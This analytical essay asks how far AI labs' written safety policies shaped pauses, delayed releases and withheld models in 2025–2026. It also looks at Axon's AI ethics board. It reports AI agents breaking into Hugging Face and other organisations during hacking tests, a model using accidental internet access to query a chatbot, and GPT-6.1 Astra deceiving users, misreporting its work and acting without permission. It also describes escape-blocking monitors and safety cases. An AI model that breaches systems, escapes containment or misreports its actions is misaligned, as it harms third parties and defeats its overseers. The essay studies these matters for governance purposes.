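The three-day delay hardly mattered, but the missing techniques were probably the most serious of these problems, because a test that doesn't show a model's full ability can place it below a threshold it has crossed.

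Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could not have found most of these problems. But it loosened the rule after two of the four breaches. It had respectable reasons, since staff had rushed tests to meet the three-month deadline and nobody knew how to measure the safety margin reliably. Still, none of the breaches is known to have delayed or changed a release, and the company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

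### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The policy's clearest effect on a release, and one of its smallest, was a short delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, shortly before the launch, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it.

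There was no public incident to respond to, and all the commercial pressure favoured launching on time. The policy also meant that if the model had reached Level 3 in the test, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that were not yet finished. Without the policy, the staff might still have worried and Amodei might still have listened, but a warning is easier to act on when a written rule already specifies what the company must do if the warning proves correct. Infobae's account is second-hand, based on what people at Anthropic told Bloomberg.

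The episode is also the closest thing in the public record to a private warning that delayed a release. The safety team seems to have warned Amodei directly as part of its ordinary work, without using the channel for reporting breaches.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Since October 2024 the policy had required evidence that a model was well short of a threshold, so when the tests were unclear, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards.

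The protections included classifiers, separate AI programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic had published plans for them seven months before the release, so they were not a reaction to a last-minute scare. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange in which Amodei listed Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biological material among the decisions that showed its commitment to safety, and thezvi agreed that these decisions had been expensive.

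Anthropic would probably have added some protection against bioweapons without a policy. The policy most likely changed the timing and strength of that protection. It made engineers build the safeguards before any model needed them, and then made the company use them in a doubtful case. There is no sign that it delayed the launch.

However, Anthropic had edited the rules twice in the two months before. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Opus 4 was about to become Anthropic's first model with Level 3 safeguards, so the company would now have had to define tests for Level 4. Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

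On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the Level 3 security standard. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company argued that a bioweapons disaster was more likely to come from large numbers of users getting round the filters than from a stolen model, and that few employees would be capable of the theft.

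That argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in October 2024. If Anthropic's security did not yet meet the old standard, the edit let the company avoid choosing between delaying the launch and breaking its policy. If it did, Anthropic gained little by making the change a week before launch. Anthropic has not published an assessment against the old wording, so the first explanation seems more likely but remains unproven. The policy probably improved the safeguards on Opus 4, but Anthropic probably also weakened the policy because the launch was close.

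### Dropping the pledge to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

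Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it stopped to build better protections while its competitors carried on, the most careless developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the strongest models and have less influence over other developers. The world could end up less safe than if Anthropic had kept going. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also considered fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for capabilities nobody had yet seen.

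The policy now replaces the general pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, until Anthropic's own protections are as good. A company in a close race with less careful rivals meets neither condition, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

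Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the new version among several criticisms of Anthropic because it abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The more general objection is that a policy does not bind a company that can rewrite it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider can veto a change. Anthropic removed the pledge before it had ever forced a pause, at a time when the company's own tests suggested that the pledge might soon matter.

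Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company never hid its power to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

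Both sides are partly right. Rewriting a public policy needs the board's approval and attracts criticism, which is probably enough to stop an executive from ignoring it to avoid a week's delay, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It isn't enough to make a company give up its position in the market. The revisions have tightened the policy as well as loosened it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

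### Claude Mythos Preview and the summer pauses

In April 2026, weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because its ability to find weaknesses in software would also help attackers break in. It gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the policy did not require this restriction. A revision on 2 April had only clarified that Anthropic could hold back a model even when the policy did not require it. The policy may have helped indirectly, since Anthropic had built up staff and routines for testing dangerous abilities under it. But the executives seem to have made the decision themselves. Amodei has cited the delay of Mythos as evidence that Anthropic puts its mission first. thezvi accepts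 that the delay was costly, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the decision in several of the cases Amodei listed.

Amodei had made a similar decision before the policy existed. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then about 50 people, finished training the first Claude. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that he chose not to release it because he feared starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The choice probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. His temperament, rather than the policy, could therefore plausibly explain everything the company has held back since.

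Incidents explain the pauses in the summer of 2026 better than the policy does. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests. At the end of August it disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). These were the kinds of activity that had gone wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI, and no rule in the policy called for pausing them. Anthropic had at first played down the break-ins, telling Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter.

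Fortune (2026) also reported new controls. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before it disclosed the break-ins, so the incidents probably don't account for all of the change.

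### Reaching the threshold for AI research

The policy became relevant again in the autumn through its threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.4 had narrowed in July. Under the new wording, the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall rate of progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold was meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

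The evaluation organisation METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence the same way, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

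Anthropic changed what it told investors in the same weeks. In an amendment to the prospectus it had filed in October, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a second amendment, on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The safety report for its newest released model, dated 9 November, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements can both be true because the safety report covers a single model, while the amendment covers the company's research as a whole.

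METR's finding may have hastened the declaration. Legal risk may have too, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. McCandlish had his own reasons to reconsider, because he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and had promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy. Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July but still declared it met four months later.

Meeting the threshold had only limited consequences. Once a Risk Report covers a model that meets it, Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts the public version. It must delay development only if the conditions about competitors are met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports a criticism by Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He alleged that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about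 uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors that AI able to build itself is their competitive advantage.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

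The waiting period goes further than version 3.4 of the policy, which lets Anthropic start using a riskier model internally and gives it 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis. The waiting period keeps the model out of research on its successors for two weeks, so staff have time to find problems before it can influence the next model. Older models can still do that research in the meantime.

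Mathur describes how Anthropic planned to use the six weeks in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, many of them from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

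Much of this resembles the policy's plan for a company that has reached the AI research threshold, which Anthropic had declared it had reached 20 days earlier. The policy may therefore have shaped how the company used the delay. But it almost certainly did not require the delay, because that duty applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither Scripps News nor the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives the policy as a reason.

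Amodei also denied that any incident at Anthropic, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. But in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He urged every frontier company to act as if the break-in had happened to them. So the break-in probably did contribute to the November delay, by changing what Amodei thought was prudent.

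The effect of staff pressure is harder to assess. Six days before the announcement, Axios published employees' fears about unreleased models. But in that article, Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a delay, for security reasons, to a recent model's pre-training. If this was the same delay, the article cannot have caused it, although the private arguments it described might have.

The executives' judgement looks like the most direct cause of the delay, and they acted despite strong financial pressures, including computing bills that Anthropic has to pay whether or not it has a new model to sell. Anthropic had warned investors in its October prospectus only in general terms that it might put its public purpose first, but its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. Nolan's report of a rise of about 7% probably used an earlier price.

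The delay is in tension with the case for version 3.0. In February Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but in November it slowed down without waiting for other developers. The argument and the delay are compatible if six weeks is short enough to keep Anthropic close to the leading developers. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wants a law that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match, which is close to the pledge Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier.

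### Whether anyone outside can check

The strongest doubts about the delay are about whether it happened as Anthropic described. Anthropic had not published a schedule for its next model, so outsiders have only its word that training would otherwise have begun in November. Late chips or unfinished software often delay large training runs, and a company could present such a delay as caution. Transferring more than 100 people would be an expensive way to support a false account, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the transfers either.

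The timing of the executives' decision also matters. The original start date fell in the same month as the share sale, and the accounts of the announcement do not show whether Anthropic had decided on the delay before investors bought. Dated training plans, computing reservations and minutes from October would do much to answer both questions.

METR's investigation does not supply the missing evidence, although METR had unusual access. Its internal data covered mid-August to late October, before training was planned to start. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that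 publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but the same argument would apply equally to the records that could confirm the delay.

Anthropic has begun to admit outside reviewers, called embedded evaluators, who could inspect such records without publishing them and observe what happens in January. Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, but neither the WPXI nor the Scripps News report gives a standard for judging that progress. Without a standard, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic resumed training because the safety work was done or only because six weeks had passed.

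## OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model in 2026

No single incident or rule explains Anthropic's delay in November. The causes are easier to trace for four comparable decisions that OpenAI made between July and September 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, released a model called GPT-6 Astra with restrictions, paused training again in September, and withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Both pauses followed an incident, and both release decisions followed test results.

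### The rules OpenAI had in place

Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. For cyberattacks, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful security flaws and ways to exploit them. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

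A Critical rating halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower, and release it only if that risk was "medium" or lower, as quoted in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The 2025 version dropped the lower levels, and its test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement.

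The Safety Advisory Group makes that judgement first, and the chief executive makes the final one. The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisory group. Company leaders brief it on the safety tests of major models, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in September 2024. That left Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, the only director who kept his seat through the events of 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer.

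In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that kept the committee under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safeguards and stop releases, even those that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Kolter sits on the foundation's board. He can observe meetings of the business's board but is not a member of it. Soon after the agreements, he declined to say whether the committee had ever held back a model.

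California's SB 53 makes a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, enforceable. Its highest tier for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold, but it doesn't require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier. The document does rule out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Breaking the stricter promise to stop development would therefore mainly damage OpenAI's reputation.

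### The two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a small pause unrelated to any threshold. Staff had been trying out a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company cut off access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

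The break-in at Hugging Face the same month was more serious because it harmed another company. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents attacked the platform while trying to complete a task, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It resumed this work gradually, after checking each type. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

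OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The dates suggest that the break-in mattered more. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. If the two-week pause was over by the announcement, it had begun by 4 August. Worrying test results may already have been coming in by then, but on 1 September OpenAI described the pause as following the break-in and did not mention the results.

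The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI says its new safety measures were not solely a response to the breach. That can be true of the measures as a whole even if the breach led to the pause.

No published rule called for the pause. The *Preparedness Framework* covers what OpenAI must do before a release and, for Critical models, during development, but it lists no incident that should stop training. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a plan for containing and investigating safety incidents, but it also does not specify which incidents should stop a training run.

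OpenAI described the effect of the decision as "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects still had to be moved to more secure environments. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The pause also produced a rule for stopping work. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof was the opposite at NASA, where Rodney Rocha, the engineer who wanted photographs of Columbia, had to show that the damage was dangerous before managers would act.

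### GPT-6 Astra

The morning after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

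It isn't clear that OpenAI did everything the framework required. The framework required it to halt development, but it kept working on Astra wherever it judged the controls strong enough. OpenAI could argue that Astra was only possibly Critical at that point, and that the new controls counted as the safeguards it had to specify. But it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, and it mentioned no new version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

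Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the test material in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched Astra find new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into complete attacks.

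OpenAI concluded that it could still sell Astra with enough safeguards. It limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In tests of attempts to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards were meant to catch the forbidden requests that Astra did not refuse.

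Staff also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is a good result for Astra, although a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

The release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it had published no launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay lasted. The safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

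The framework probably affected this decision. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold 16 months earlier, Astra had played no part in the break-in, and the restrictions addressed the danger that the threshold describes. However, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April for similar reasons, though no rule required it. OpenAI might have limited Astra's cyber abilities without a framework, but it would have had less reason to stop internal work within a day of an uncertain test result.

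The break-in may also have made OpenAI apply the framework more strictly. In February, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that critics thought the same framework required, and defended itself by calling the wording ambiguous. When it was uncertain in August, it chose the more cautious option. A Critical rating is more serious than a High one, which may be enough to explain the difference, but OpenAI had also just seen its agents attack a real company.

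### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, which the model used to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, which matches IT之家's report that the stoppage lasted 11 days.

Another report by the same outlet linked the pause to a growing number of cases in which AI agents had reached sensitive systems. Those cases may have influenced how widely OpenAI applied the pause, but the September incident is the most likely trigger because the 11 days run from its date.

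The *Preparedness Framework* did not require this pause either. The monitoring rule from August might have stopped the run in which the incident happened, but it did not require OpenAI to stop the others. The public accounts do not identify who decided to stop those too. The decision was reasonable, because other runs might have had the same kind of error.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws in its environments and barred internet access before resuming training.

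The pause led to repairs that made a similar escape less likely. It also showed that the summer's repairs had been incomplete, though OpenAI had considered them good enough to restart its largest run. Outsiders could not check whether the company was ready this time. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, had not verified the fixes OpenAI reported to them.

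OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, but gave no figure. Eleven days is short compared with the months it takes to develop a frontier model, but the pause came just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi judged that this release put Anthropic ahead at the high end of the market.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra next, but on 28 September, while the training of other models was still on hold, it announced that it would not release the model. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes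 turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

The *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for honesty or for staying within a task, but it was still relevant to the decision. Before releasing a model with Critical cyber abilities, OpenAI must be satisfied that the model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. The framework includes several possible arguments for this, such as that the model reliably follows instructions and shows very little sign of deception. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely, its test results weakened both of these arguments. OpenAI could still have relied on others, such as close monitoring, so the framework did not clearly forbid the release.

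Altman told CNBC that the decision was "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. That is plausible, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and a company might hold back such a product without any safety process. Safety and commercial concerns both favored withholding the model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But OpenAI also had a reason to release something, since Anthropic was ahead and OpenAI's latest training was on hold.

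This is still the clearest of the four cases in which an internal test changed a decision. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled after its researchers found a problem, before the public had seen the model. No one has linked the model to an incident outside the company, and OpenAI said the model was not among those affected by the September pause.

The break-in at Hugging Face may have helped indirectly. Afterwards, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, its alignment work focused on whether the model respected security restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short on staying within scope.

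OpenAI probably gave up little by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. In November, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until it met the company's safety standards.

### Who decided, and whether the framework worked

OpenAI mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. The advisory group probably had some part in the Astra decision, because under the framework it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the group pressed for more caution than executives wanted or agreed with them. The committee's role is even less clear. It could have demanded a delay, been told of one management had already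 chosen, or heard about it afterwards. OpenAI promises to document the reports made to the advisory group and the group's reasoning, so records that could answer some of these questions should exist.

Without those records, it is unclear how much the written rules mattered. The best argument that they did is how quickly OpenAI acted. It concluded one night in August that Astra might be Critical and announced a partial pause the next day. Without a threshold, executives would first have had to agree on whether the result was alarming and what to do about it. OpenAI has since pledged to slow or stop work on systems it cannot make safe enough, "as we have done before". It also added an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company.

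The rules did much less to address the danger that caused harm. The framework required OpenAI to test how well its models could hack, and the break-in happened during such a test. The framework mainly covered criminals using a released model and models acting on their own after deployment. It included much less about what an unreleased model might do during testing. On 18 August OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

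OpenAI probably would not have paused training in July and August, or again in September, without the incidents, since no threshold or published rule required it to. It probably would have paused even without the framework, because a company whose models have just escaped has urgent practical reasons to stop and fix the problem. There is a stronger case that the framework changed the decision on Astra, although the break-in may have made executives more willing to follow it.

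### Requiring a safety case before training

In September OpenAI proposed using safety cases, a procedure that would apply before anything went wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Researchers had suggested the method for AI by 2024, when *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

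A capability threshold requires extra safeguards only once tests suggest that a model may be dangerous. With a safety case, the developer must give a convincing reason before it goes ahead. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot affect anything outside its training environment because the network blocks all outside traffic and monitors will stop any attempt to get around the block. Failed escape attempts by other models could be evidence that the network block works. To test the monitors, staff could plant fake attempts and count how many the monitors catch.

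A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. A case like this for the 20 September run would have included a false claim about the network, and testing that claim might have exposed the configuration error before the model found it.

The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September apply this approach to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the details. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models detect that they are being tested, and use intermediate versions of a model to attack its own restricted environment. They should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later. A serious alarm should be able to pause a training run automatically.

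Under the most important proposed change, several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Someone who wanted to train a doubtful model would have to persuade all of them.

The reviewers would all be OpenAI managers, so the review would not be independent. The research leader might also be responsible for the run under review. OpenAI's answer is to make senior managers accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a personal reason to prevent accidents, but it could also give them a reason to understate those that happen, which is one argument for records that they cannot edit.

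The guidelines cover only training, so they do not change the chief executive's authority over releases. OpenAI doubted that it could yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in other industries. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also now believed that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it monitored all internal use of models with tools. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

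These measures would have made both the July break-in and the September escape harder. OpenAI has changed less about how it decides whether a model can move to the next stage, and it does not promise that the advisory group or the board committee will look at each decision.

### Limits for the whole industry

These rules bind only OpenAI, but its leaders wanted competitors to accept similar ones. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports his warning that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers could improve their oversight.

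Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted limits on how far AI could surpass human abilities, because even a model with good goals could become impossible to control if people no longer understood it. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. Before crossing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would concern whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing.

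The essay used the September pause to argue for common standards. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors and cannot tell whether they are equally careful. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the proposed standards were meant to keep cautious developers from falling behind. If the standards worked, OpenAI would also have less reason to use the framework clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival.

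OpenAI suggested measuring progress with a combination of perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models, and promised to publish its own results.

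Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also left open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen if a company broke the limit. Amodei's essay of the same day gave those jobs to government agencies or licensed outsiders with the power to block training or release.

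Perplexity would also have been little help with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to keep the model's base and train it again, which suggests that the problem was the finished model's behavior, not how well it predicted text. The researchers who stopped the release had found the problem by testing whether the model told the truth and asked for permission.

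## Outside reviewers at AI companies, from Axon's ethics board to embedded evaluators

OpenAI's researchers found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company's executives withheld the model. Outsiders had no known part in the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outside reviewers work inside their companies, but giving outsiders a say is an older idea. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board of outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. The company followed the board's advice in 2019 but ignored it in 2022.

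### Axon's board and the Taser drone

In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that "for a time" they had seen their influence in some of the company's decisions. The board may well have changed Axon's decision here, but Axon also had reason to hold back because San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition the month before, and other cities were considering similar bans.

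In spring 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, and the board voted eight to four against it. Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* says the board objected because Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within about two weeks Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones at schools and other likely targets and surround those places with cameras streaming live video.

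*The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, argued it was time to build the technology and start a public discussion of how to use it ethically. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes the reply of Barry Friedman, a board member, that Axon could not have had a working product for a couple of years, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board". It also quotes Smith, who thought it unfortunate that members had left before the company could hear or answer their technical questions. Smith had a point, since the board had not yet examined the plan for schools, but that was because he had announced it first. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses Axon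 of bypassing its own commitment to consult the board.

Axon had already paused the project when nine members announced their resignations on 6 June. The Washington Examiner counts 12 board members in all, and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counts 13. Only eight people had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had not voted against it. That person may have objected more to Axon bypassing the board than to the drone.

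The vote alone did not stop Axon, which had known the result for weeks when it made the announcement. The resignations probably did more, because they gave reporters nine well-informed critics whom Axon itself had chosen. Protests on social media added to the pressure, and EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked the people who took part. One of EFF's lawyers had sat on the board until that week, so the group had no obvious reason to play down the board's part.

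Resigning is a strong threat, but a board member can carry it out only once. After the June 2022 resignations, Axon had three or four of its original advisers left and had only paused work on its Taser-armed drone. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a company that makes military drones. Advisers without binding authority can influence executives who are undecided or want their approval. When executives have made up their minds, advisers have to create consequences for ignoring them, which usually means going public.

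### Six days at OpenAI

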